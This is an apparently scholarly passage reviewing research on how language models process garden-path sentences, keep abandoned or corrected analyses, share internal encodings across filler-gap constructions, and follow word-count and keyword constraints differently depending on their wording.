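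One possible reason models underpredict the slowdown is that they keep more analyses open than people do, so the correct one is still available when the critical word arrives. Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that predict a sentence's structure along with its words, varying the number of analyses kept at each word from 1 to 1,000. Keeping only a few generally increased the predicted slowdown, but it stayed far below the human one, even when they removed every correct analysis by hand. A network restricted to the wrong reading apparently still gives too much probability to a word that this reading makes ungrammatical. Timkey and colleagues infer that people do extra work that surprisal doesn't capture, such as rebuilding the structure.

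Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) dispute this inference in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal matched human reading times on garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. The table shows the share of the human slowdown that the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after "remained".

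| Garden-path sentence | What removes the ambiguity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" | "who was" before "fed" | 7% | 73% |
| "The girl found the lamb remained calm" | "that" after "found" | 19% | 83% |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" | a comma after "attacked" | 15% | 73% |

The training also improved predictions of reading times for ordinary text, and training on one type of garden-path sentence partly carried over to the others. But for a contrast between relative clauses that researchers usually attribute to memory, the best model captured only 22% of the human effect.

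These results don't contradict those of Timkey and colleagues, whose networks learned from text and its structure, not from reading times. The results here show that some set of word probabilities can produce most of the human slowdown, but not that learning to predict text leads to it. Yoshida and colleagues themselves worry that if researchers can train a model however they like, no result could count against the theory that surprisal explains reading difficulty.

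Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, replace surprisal with a measure of how far each word changes a parser's beliefs about structure:

$$\text{update}(w_i) = D\big(p(Y \mid w_1, \ldots, w_i)\,\|\,q(Y \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\big)$$

Here *Y* ranges over the possible structures of the sentence, *q* and *p* are their probabilities before and after the new word, and *D* measures how much *q* and *p* differ, with zero meaning they are identical. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" require similar updates to these probabilities, although "table" is far more surprising. In the experiment, only this measure ranked the three types of garden path in the same order of difficulty as people experienced. It still underestimated the slowdowns, and within a single type it was no better than the other measures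 at predicting which sentences people found harder.

The dispute is mainly about human reading. Surprisal at "ran" measures how unexpected the correction was, but it can't measure what remains of the first analysis afterwards. This matters for instructions because an encoded instruction has to keep affecting the output well after the model has read it.

### Two readings at once

Comprehension questions test a later stage. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, found that models and people both struggle with garden-path sentences, and that the models also had trouble when they had to paraphrase the sentence or generate a picture of it. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a model that writes out its reasoning wrote somewhat more about garden-path sentences than about their controls. It also wrote more about sentences that people found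 harder, but this correlation was just as strong for the controls, so it is not specific to garden paths.

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied the internal states of two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active on subjects, others on objects or the ends of clauses. The text "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" starts a new clause. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability. When Hanna and Mueller switched the object features off, turned the subject features up and adjusted the end-of-clause features to match, "was" became more likely than the comma. Changing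 the same number of random features had no effect.

Features for both readings were active at the same time, so the model had not selected one. Hanna and Mueller then gave Gemma complete garden-path sentences with yes-or-no questions. It answered 83.3% correctly for one type of sentence and 70.9% for the other, but the features behind these answers hardly overlapped with those behind its predictions within the sentence (0% for the first type and 0.2% for the second). Many of the features that most influenced the answers were unrelated to sentence structure. Some promoted "yes" and were usually active on phrases like "Of course".

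The lists of features are incomplete. In Pythia, the selected features alone produced a fifth of the full model's preference for one type of sentence and more than three times its preference for the other. Even so, the lists barely overlap, which is a reason to doubt that a question about a sentence measures the same thing as a prediction within it.

### A contrast that isolates the abandoned analysis

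Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, brought the priming experiment with garden paths to 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prime came before the beginning of an unrelated sentence that shared no content words with it. Ding measured whether a model then preferred "While the nurse washed the baby," or "While the nurse washed, the baby":

$$L = \log P(\text{… washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{… washed, the baby})$$

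The two strings differ only in the position of the comma. A higher *L* means a stronger preference for reading "the baby" as the object of "washed".

A model may leave out commas because the preceding sentence did, so comparing *L* after a garden-path sentence with *L* after its comma version would not be enough. Ding therefore added two primes with a verb that can't take an object, such as "slept". A fifth prime has a real object and shows how large the effect could be. The values in the table are invented.

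| Prime | Sentence | *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 2.0 |
| Garden path with comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.7 |
| No object possible | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.9 |
| No object possible, with comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.3 |
| Real object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | 2.3 |

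The contrast is a difference between two differences:

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

The first bracket compares two primes without a comma, so a general habit of leaving out commas cancels out. In the example, the difference is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. Part of this may be due to the verb, since "hunted" could make a model expect objects even if it never misread the sentence. The second bracket measures the verb's effect when a comma blocks the misreading, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Subtracting this leaves 0.7, which Ding calls the residue. It arises only when the comma is absent and the verb allows an object, so that a reader builds the object analysis and then has to abandon it.

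Replacing the garden path with the real-object prime gives (2.3 − 0.9) − 0.4 = 1.0, so the residue in the example is 70% of the effect of a real object.

In the experiment, the residue on the main set of sentences was positive in all 22 models tested and statistically reliable in 21. It averaged 0.72 nats (the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural), enough to roughly double the odds of the object reading, and was 76% as large as the effect of a real object. The residue was smaller but still positive in all 22 models on sentences that Ding had held back until the analysis was settled. It was also positive in all 24 models on the sentences from Christianson and colleagues.

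The contrast also controls for the sequence of parts of speech, a confound in the earlier priming experiments. The "hunted" and "slept" sentences have the same sequence, so the sequence alone can't produce the residue.

A more specific habit could still do so, if the model learned that this writer leaves out commas only after verbs that can take objects. To test this, Ding used the prime "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which has the same verb and no comma, but "they" can't be the verb's object. Measured against this prime and its "slept" counterpart, the residue was 0.47 nats, about two thirds of the original. Most of the effect therefore depends on a noun phrase that could have been an object.

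The string "hunted the deer" might also prime "washed the baby" even if the model doesn't analyze the whole sentence. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same string, but the deer can't be the object of "hunted". The residual effect after such primes was typically only 12% of the original, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which were among the strongest models. In these models, part of the residual effect may be a response to a familiar local pattern.

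### Where the residue comes from

A model's states depend only on the words so far, so its states for "the deer" are the same here as in the sentence where the deer really is the object. Only the states from "ran" onwards can reflect the correction, and the model can use either set of states when processing later text.

Ding used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal states with those from another input to test their effect. Replacing the states of "the deer" with those from the comma version, where the deer is already a subject, left on average 37% of the residue across nine models. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it left about 1%, with an uncertainty range reaching about 20%. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the residue intact on average. In the two largest models, the residue nearly doubled, which suggests that the corrected states had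 been reducing it.

States from the comma version also carry information about the comma, which might explain the result. Ding therefore took replacement states from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma but still doesn't allow the deer to be an object. In seven models, only 4% to 47% of the residue remained. When the replacement states came from a slightly different context with the same object analysis, 70% to 111% remained. The change of analysis, not the replacement itself, therefore removed the residue.

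A probe trained on noun phrases without a comma could also tell objects from subjects after a comma, with 96% to 99% accuracy. But in four of seven models, shifting the states along the probe's direction removed no more of the residue than random shifts did, so the part of the state that the probe reads accounts for only some of the effect.

Together, these experiments come close to meeting the three tests of abstract encoding. The role of "the deer" carries over to sentences with other nouns and verbs, it changes when the verb or pronoun rules out an object, and replacing the states that encode it changes later predictions. The main reservation comes from the passive sentences, which suggest that the strongest models also respond to the local string.

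The same primes had a second effect, which Ding calls adaptation. The more surprising "ran" was, the better prepared most models were for another garden path of the same kind. To test whether the surprise itself was responsible, Ding kept the beginning of each prime fixed and varied only what followed "the deer". More surprising continuations increased adaptation in the three models that had shown it before and made almost no difference in the other two. The residue thus fits the residual-activation account of priming, and the adaptation fits error-driven learning.

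Some of Ding's predictions failed. One was that a model's expectation of an object would predict its surprisal at a later garden path, but this held in only 6 of 15 models on the held-back sentences. Ding also tried to strengthen the misreading with an introductory sentence, but this attempt failed its own check. Ding chose the contrast after looking at results from two models, although the held-back sentences provide an independent test of it.

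### Problems with copying the human experiments

Ding also had 12 models write their own continuations of "While the nurse washed". When the contrast included all four primes, the residue raised the share of continuations with an object by 5.0 percentage points on average. When it included only the garden path and its comma version, as in the human experiment, garden-path primes reliably increased such continuations in only 4 of the 12 models. They reduced the share in 7 of the 8 Llama and Qwen models, by 17.6 points in Llama-3.1-70B.

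The models had kept the abandoned analysis, but they were also writing garden-path sentences of their own, which masked it in the simple comparison. These sentences made up as much as 29% of continuations after a garden-path prime, but at most 2.4% after a comma prime. The verb in such a continuation has no object, so the continuation counts against the residue. Without these continuations, the simple comparison was positive in all 12 models. People had completed the sentences aloud, so they had no punctuation to imitate. A researcher who had copied the human design exactly would have concluded that most of the larger models discard the abandoned analysis.

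Comprehension questions could not replace priming either. Models often answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?", and more often when a longer description delayed the correction, as people do. But in the ten models that could answer the control questions, the sentences that produced more wrong answers did not produce a larger residue (correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15). Noise probably doesn't explain this, since each measure was consistent with itself. The result agrees with what Hanna and Mueller found inside Gemma, and is one more reason not to rely on asking a model which of two limits applies.

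### Corrected statements and revised instructions

In a garden-path sentence, the reader's own analysis is wrong. Ding also tested the more familiar case in which the text itself states something and then corrects it, as in "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The text continued "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of "Thursday" and "Monday". In the control, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" still appeared but had never applied to the meeting. The test had 200 such items, covering days, places, professions and other facts.

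In eight of nine models, the old value shifted the prediction towards itself by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than in the control. In the exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prediction shifted away from the old value. A shift towards the old value would change the model's answer only where the odds were already close. In Llama-3.1-70B, the shift was 1.88 nats, which multiplies the odds of "Thursday" by about 6.6. If the model would otherwise favour "Monday" by 1,000 to 1, it would still favour it by about 150 to 1.

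The old value reached the answer by a different route than in garden-path sentences. Ding blocked attention between chosen positions, which stops information from passing directly from one to the other. In six models, the pull toward the old value survived when the answer could not attend to the old statement, but disappeared when the positions after that statement were also blocked from attending to it. The old value had apparently reached the answer through later text, including the correction itself. In the other three models, including the two largest, the answer drew on the old statement directly.

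The same could happen with a revised instruction. After "Answer using exactly eight words. Correction: answer using exactly twelve words", the model can still use the states it computed for the first limit, because the second sentence adds new states without changing the earlier ones. If instructions behave like Ding's statements, the eight-word limit should still have some influence on the answer, and deleting it should work better than correcting it.

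However, Ding's test used statements rather than instructions. To complete "the meeting is on", a model only has to choose between two words it has just read. To follow a length limit, it has to fit a whole answer to a number that may never appear in that answer. An influence that is measurable on one word could vanish over a whole answer, or it could shift the length slightly at every point where the model might stop. Ding also presented the text without the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's, and most of the models were base models. Of the two instruction-tuned models in this test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear pull and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the reverse.

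Researchers have begun to test revised instructions directly, mostly with agents that carry out tasks on websites. *DynaRev* (2026) gives an agent a task and then further instructions that add to, relax or replace earlier requirements. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) includes cases in which a user starts with extra constraints and later retracts them. It creates these cases by adding constraints to an existing request, so the original request could serve as a control. If an agent behaved differently after a retraction than after the original request alone, the retracted constraint might still be affecting it. But the agent may have acted on the constraint before the user retracted it, and those earlier steps could also explain the difference.

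It also matters whether the user withdraws a requirement or replaces it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for withdrawn evidence, since an answer may still be correct after one reason for it has gone. If a user drops a requirement to answer in eight words, an eight-word answer is still acceptable, and only an excess of such answers over many trials would suggest that the old requirement still affects the model. If the user changes the requirement to twelve words, an eight-word answer is an error, though the model may have miscounted.

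## Interventions that look for shared sentence structure inside a model

A model that correctly predicts how questions and relative clauses continue may use one mechanism for both or a separate mechanism for each, and its predictions would look the same either way. Priming provides some evidence of a shared mechanism, since one sentence is unlikely to affect another that the model treats as unrelated. But the sentences may be connected only by shared words or similar meanings.

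An intervention can test more directly whether a model uses the same internal states for different constructions. Researchers find a change to the internal states that alters the model's predictions for one construction, then make the same change while the model reads another. If the predictions shift in the same way, the model probably uses the changed part of the state for both constructions. Ding's patching of garden-path sentences showed which states mattered, but not whether the model also uses them for other constructions.

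### Fillers and gaps

Most of this research uses questions like "What did the student make?" and relative clauses like "the robot that the student made". In both, the verb's object comes before the verb, which leaves an empty place after it. Linguists call the object the filler, the empty place the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Many words can separate the filler and the gap, so a model that tracked only neighbouring words would miss the link.

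A model's next-word predictions show whether it predicts a gap. "I know who the man liked" can end with a full stop, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". The two texts differ in only one word, so any difference between the predictions must come from that word.

### How the search works

A network may spread one property over many of the numbers in an internal state and use each number for several properties. Swapping individual numbers between two inputs could therefore change too much or too little. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search to deal with this. The method rotates the state onto new axes, swaps the values on some of those axes, and rotates the state back. Studies of grammar usually swap the value on one axis, so they need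 to find only one direction.

Researchers first choose a layer and a token position, such as the position of "liked". The model reads a base text, "I know that the man liked", and a source text, "I know who the man liked", which produce the states *b* and *s* at that point. The intervention gives the base state the source's value along a direction *a*, a vector of length 1, and leaves the rest of the state alone:

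$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

Suppose *b* = (1, 2), *s* = (8, 3) and *a* = (0.6, 0.8). The values along *a* are 2.2 for the base and 7.2 for the source, so the intervention moves the base state 5 units along *a*, to (4, 6). The model then continues its computation from the edited state. If the direction carries the information that there is a filler, the model should predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

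The search begins with a random direction and adjusts it over many such pairs to make the source's continuation as probable as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the finished direction on new pairs, usually with a score from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{p(\text{him})}{p(\text{.})} + \log\frac{p'(\text{.})}{p'(\text{him})}$$

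Here *p* and *p′* are the probabilities before and after the intervention. If "him" is 8 times as probable as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 4 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the score is the natural logarithm of 8 × 4, or about 3.5. A score of zero means the intervention had no effect.

### Seven English constructions

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied this method to Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The arrows in the table point to the expected next word or words.

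| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → . | I wonder if the man liked → him |
| Main question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
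| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

In the single-source experiments, they learned a direction from one construction and tested it on all seven. In the leave-one-out experiments, they learned it from six and tested it on the seventh. They also tested each direction on two controls without a filler-gap contrast. One was agreement between subject and verb ("is" or "are"). The other contrasted verbs like "ran", which calls for a full stop, with verbs like "liked", which calls for "him". The main experiment used the same two next words.

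In single-clause sentences, the directions affected constructions left out of training significantly more than they affected either control, at every position. The second control is informative mainly at the verb, because its paired sentences don't differ before then in whether an object will follow, so an earlier swap could not have much effect whatever the direction encoded. The result at the verb suggests that the direction encodes more than "end the sentence here".

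Transfer was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy (both people or both things). This held even within one construction, although animacy doesn't change the structure. Boguraev and colleagues compare this effect to the lexical boost in priming. In questions, however, changing the animacy also changes "who" to "what", so the effect could come from the word as well as its meaning.

Boguraev and colleagues had expected common constructions, which a model sees often in training, to be good sources of transfer and rare ones to benefit from it. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, but a construction's frequency was only weakly linked to its strength as a source. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction but were poor sources, and topicalization was rare but received little transfer. The researchers attribute both exceptions to these constructions being unlike the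 others. This is plausible, since transfer was generally stronger between similar constructions, but they proposed it after seeing the results, which cover only seven constructions.

Directions learned on single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to two-clause sentences. The effect dropped at the first verb and only partly recovered by the second. The shared representation therefore generalizes better across different constructions than to longer versions of the same construction.

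### Less training text and more languages

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) tested the role of frequency in a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. The table gives the scores at 100 million tokens of training.

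| Direction learned on | Score on questions | Score on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Even the lowest score corresponds to multiplying the odds of the source's continuation by about 500. But each direction worked best on its own construction. Transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one, the reverse of what Desai and Nair had predicted, though this asymmetry disappeared with further training. This result and the exceptions among the seven constructions make it doubtful that frequency explains which constructions act as sources. The animacy effect did appear again.

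Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, learned directions in one language and tested them in others. They used four models, fifteen languages and three phenomena: number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies. Not every language has every phenomenon, and the filler-gap test covered only seven European languages. For all three phenomena, transfer between languages was significantly stronger than transfer to controls, which included other phenomena and unrelated next words (such as "dog" after "The man beside the car").

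Directions transferred less well between languages with less similar grammars, and grammatical similarity explained transfer better than membership in the same language family did. In the one model with public training data, directions from languages with more training text tended to transfer better, but this relationship was weak for two of the three phenomena, and the comparison included at most 13 languages.

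Languages with similar grammars also tend to share tokens and related words, and the experiment couldn't separate these influences. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't fully explain it. Unlike crosslingual priming, these interventions identify a part of the internal state that can produce the effect.

### Directions that a model doesn't normally use

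The main objection to these studies is that researchers search for a direction by optimising the same effect they then report. An internal state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the search may find a direction that changes the output even though the model doesn't use it when it processes ordinary text.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen. Imagine a state with two numbers. The first is 2 when there is a filler and 0 when there isn't, but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but would change the output if it took another value. A search could select the diagonal between them. Swapping along that diagonal moves the base state from (0, 0) to (1, 1), giving the second number a value it never normally has. The output then changes as predicted, although neither number controls it when the model runs normally.

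In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few assumptions, a search that isn't limited to rotations can match any network to any algorithm if it is flexible enough. They then ran searches on Pythia models, using texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Flexible searches found a perfect match even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

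An untrained model is therefore a useful control, and so is one at the very start of training. Desai and Nair's model scored about 0.8 after 1 million tokens, compared with about 3 after 10 million and over 8 from around 50 million onward. Searching for a single direction doesn't seem to produce large effects in a model that has learned little.

Random directions are a weaker control. In Arora and colleagues' tests of Pythia models, random directions scored 0.05 or less on average, while directions found by the search scored between 3.9 and 10.7. This shows that an arbitrary change isn't enough, but the random directions weren't optimised, so the comparison doesn't answer the objection. Arora and colleagues therefore also ran the search with arbitrary next words as the goal, and it partly succeeded. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the search originally scored 10.74 and an ordinary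 probe 3.66. After an adjustment for success with arbitrary words, the search scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24.

Testing on new material is a better answer to the objection, because a direction that relies on accidental features of the training sentences should fail on other sentences. Sutter and colleagues' flexible search did fail when the test sentences contained new names. But testing on a new construction may not be enough if it reuses the same words. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested directions on filler-gap sentences with both new vocabulary and new templates, and the directions generalised poorly. This result is the most serious challenge to the earlier ones. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues addressed part of it by testing their directions with new next words, and the transfer between languages stayed largely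 intact. However, they kept the words before the prediction the same.

Kumon and Yanaka also used activation patching, which involves no search. They replaced the outputs of whole components, including attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions. In Pythia 1B, the same three heads contributed in all the filler-gap constructions, and the pattern held for new words and templates. This supports a shared mechanism only in a weaker sense, since one head could pass on different information for each construction. When they amplified the three heads, the model did better on a grammar benchmark for both filler-gap and other long-range dependencies, so the heads probably have a more general function.

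The same method found no common mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as "no" or a question. Different components handled these words in different contexts. Patching therefore doesn't always find a shared mechanism, and similar behaviour across constructions doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Another check is whether a direction's effect varies with the model's own behaviour. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, learned directions from simple questions like "I saw what she got" and tested them on sentences with two joined verbs. People accept a gap in "I know what she looked down and saw" but barely accept one in "I know what she hates art and loves". The directions worked better on sentences where the model predicted a gap more strongly. Part of this correlation is automatic, because even replacing the base sentence's entire computation with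 the source sentence's would have little effect if the model predicted much the same continuation for both.

### What an intervention on instructions would have to show

A direction can also transfer well but encode something less abstract than it seems to. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". They found what looked like a perfect representation of this relation, but further analysis showed that it was made up of two separate representations of the words themselves.

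The same could happen with instructions. Researchers could learn a direction from "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Answer using exactly twelve words". That direction might work on the "Do not" and "Avoid" wordings only because every version contains "eight" or "twelve". A better training pair keeps the number fixed and changes the requirement, as in "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Answer using at most eight words". The test pair would be "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" and "Do not use more than eight words". A direction that encodes the requirement should work on this pair, while one that encodes the word "exactly" should fail.

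An intervention learned on one wording must therefore also work on other wordings, including some with new vocabulary and a new structure. Some evidence suggests that this is achievable for sentence structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) modelled internal states as combinations of words and their grammatical roles. They could edit a model's state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their analysis also extended to new pairings of words and roles, such as "scientist" as a subject when the training sentences used it only in other roles.

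Function vectors and instruction vectors, which carry a task from one input to another, have to meet the same standard. A model may need more than one direction to represent a word limit, because the limit can take many values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a search that learns how many dimensions to swap, but this extra freedom makes it more important to run controls with arbitrary goals and untrained models. Researchers would also have to measure the length of whole answers as well as check the next word.

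## The same constraint in different words

Before searching a model's internal states for a shared encoding of several wordings of the same constraint, researchers can check whether the model follows those wordings equally well. This check needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose internal states outsiders can't inspect.

The method adapts the minimal pair to instructions. A matched rewording changes how a constraint is worded but keeps the task, the requirement and the scoring rule the same. The two wordings may look quite different, unlike the sentences of a minimal pair. A model that encodes the requirement abstractly should still comply equally often with both, so the comparison tests whether compliance is invariant to wording.

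### Why most benchmarks can't isolate wording

Much of the research on instruction following uses constraints that a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or an answer in the structured data format JSON.

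Zhan and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind often express each constraint through one fixed template. IFEval's wording is more varied. Zhou and colleagues worried that a model might do well with only one phrasing of an instruction, so they had a language model rephrase each prompt and then edited the results by hand. One prompt may contain "write 450 to 500 words" and another "your response must contain 450 to 500 words".

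IFEval does not include the same item in several wordings. Two phrasings of a length limit appear with different tasks and often different numbers, and either difference could explain why a model obeys one and not the other. Changing the number alone can have a large effect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the length limit in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail many prompts that it had passed.

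### Ten ways to ask for an exact number of words

Zhan and colleagues designed their test, WISE, to remove these differences. It has 100 short factual tasks, such as naming the largest planet, each with a limit of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Every model answered every task three times under each of six wordings, giving 1,800 answers per model. A program counted the words in the whole output, including any heading or introduction.

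Two of the thirteen models, both from Google's Gemini family, returned about three words whatever the limit. The researchers' software may have extracted their answers incorrectly, so the main results cover the other eleven. In the table, *N* stands for the number. The last column gives the size of a typical miss, calculated as the average error over all answers divided by the share of answers that failed.

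| Wording | Compliance | Average miss when the answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words | 49.5% | 1.4 words |
| Do not use more or fewer than *N* words | 39.0% | 1.6 words |
| Never use more or fewer than *N* words | 40.8% | 1.5 words |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N* | 28.9% | 4.2 words |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly *N* words | 46.9% | 1.6 words |
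| Do not fail to answer using exactly *N* words | 50.1% | 1.3 words |

The "Do not use", "Never" and "Avoid using" wordings did reliably worse than the positive wording. The "Avoid giving" and "Do not fail" wordings were not reliably worse, although each contains two negative expressions, so negation and the word "avoid" don't always hurt performance.

In a second run, Zhan and colleagues repeated two of the wordings and added four new ones.

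| Wording | Compliance | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N* | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of *N* words | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from *N* | 25.2% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
| Use no word count except *N* | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |
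| Your answer should have no length other than *N* words | 36.9% | 49.2% | 13.8% |

Both repeated wordings scored almost the same as before, so chance doesn't explain the gap between them. The wording also affected whether wrong answers were too long or too short. Asked for the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the positive wording and added "here" under the "Avoid using" wording. DeepSeek Chat gave the same answer under the positive wording, but only "Jupiter" under "Use no word count except".

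Unclear instructions can't fully explain these results. The five human readers judged the wordings in the second table, and all agreed that "Answer using exactly" and "Your answer should have no length other than" demand the exact number. The models still complied about 12 percentage points less often with the "no length other than" wording. For the other four wordings, 90% to 95% of the judgments were that the number was exact. Nobody judged the "Do not" and "Never" wordings, but they are hardly less clear.

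The wording can also change which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the positive wording but fifth under "Use no word count except", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led. That wording reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs that could be ranked under both. Some reversals are noise, since 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed places between the two runs of the positive wording. The mildest "Avoid" wording reversed a slightly smaller share (7.4%), so only the larger figures are good evidence that wording changes the ranking.

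### Length, position and a familiar phrase

Zhan and colleagues used their two additional positive wordings to separate the effects of length and number position from the effect of prohibition. They tested these wordings on the nine models whose original settings they could reproduce.

| Wording | Compliance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly *N* words | 54.9% | |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly *N* words | 48.2% | −6.7 points |
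| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly *N* | 36.7% | −18.2 points |
| Avoid using any number of words other than *N* | 33.8% | −21.1 points |

The two new sentences contain no negation and are almost equally long, at 11 and 12 words. Moving the number to the end therefore reduced compliance much more than lengthening the sentence did, nearly to the level of the "Avoid using" wording. Negation can't be the whole cause of the original gap, but it may still contribute, because the experiment didn't test every combination of polarity, length and position.

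Comparing all twelve wordings suggests another possible cause. Four of them contain the phrase "exactly *N* words": the original positive wording, the longer positive one, "Do not fail" and "Avoid giving". None of the last three lost more than 6.7 points against the original. The eight wordings without the phrase lost between 8.6 and 30.5 points. These eight include the late-number wording, which contains "exactly *N*" and "words" but not next to each other.

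This would be expected if the models relied partly on a surface pattern. However, the comparison was made after the fact, and sentences with the phrase may be easier to follow for other reasons. A direct test would keep the phrase but change the requirement, as in "Do not answer using exactly eight words". A model that relied on the phrase would tend to write eight words anyway. WISE has no such control. Its exact-count instructions all require the same number, so they test invariance but not sensitivity.

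Some individual models don't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did slightly better under "Do not use" and "Never", which lack the phrase, than under the positive wording. Claude Opus 4.8 complied between 78% and 82% of the time under all six original wordings, but its compliance was 64.3% with the longer positive wording, 35.7% with the late number and 24.0% with "Use no word count except". If Zhan and colleagues had tested only the first six, Opus would have looked almost completely unaffected by wording. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, fell from 54.7% under the positive wording to 4.7% under "Avoid using".

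### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues then tried three other constraints, each phrased as a positive instruction, a direct prohibition and an "avoid" instruction. One required a given keyword to appear exactly once, another required 8 to 12 words, and the third required valid JSON with certain fields and nothing else. The table shows averages across the six models tested in every experiment. For the exact count, it uses results from the "Do not use" and "Avoid using" wordings.

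| Constraint | Positive | Prohibition | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of words | 47.2% | 35.3% | 22.6% |
| Keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Valid JSON only | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The keyword result is the most revealing because models could fail either by repeating the word or by leaving it out, and they mostly left it out. Across the seven models tested, including one Gemini model, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under the "avoid" wording, while repeated use became rarer. Many models seem to have treated an instruction to avoid using the word more or fewer times than required as an instruction to avoid the word itself, though prohibitions that name a word cause problems of their own. The effect was far from universal. Compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3% for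 GPT-4o mini but rose slightly, from 88.0% to 91.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

With the wider range of 8 to 12 words, the "avoid" wording lowered the success rate by only 8.8 percentage points, and the drop under the direct prohibition was too small to be reliable. But the success rate started high, which makes the effect of "avoid" look smaller than it is. The share of failed answers nearly doubled, from 10.6% to 19.4%.

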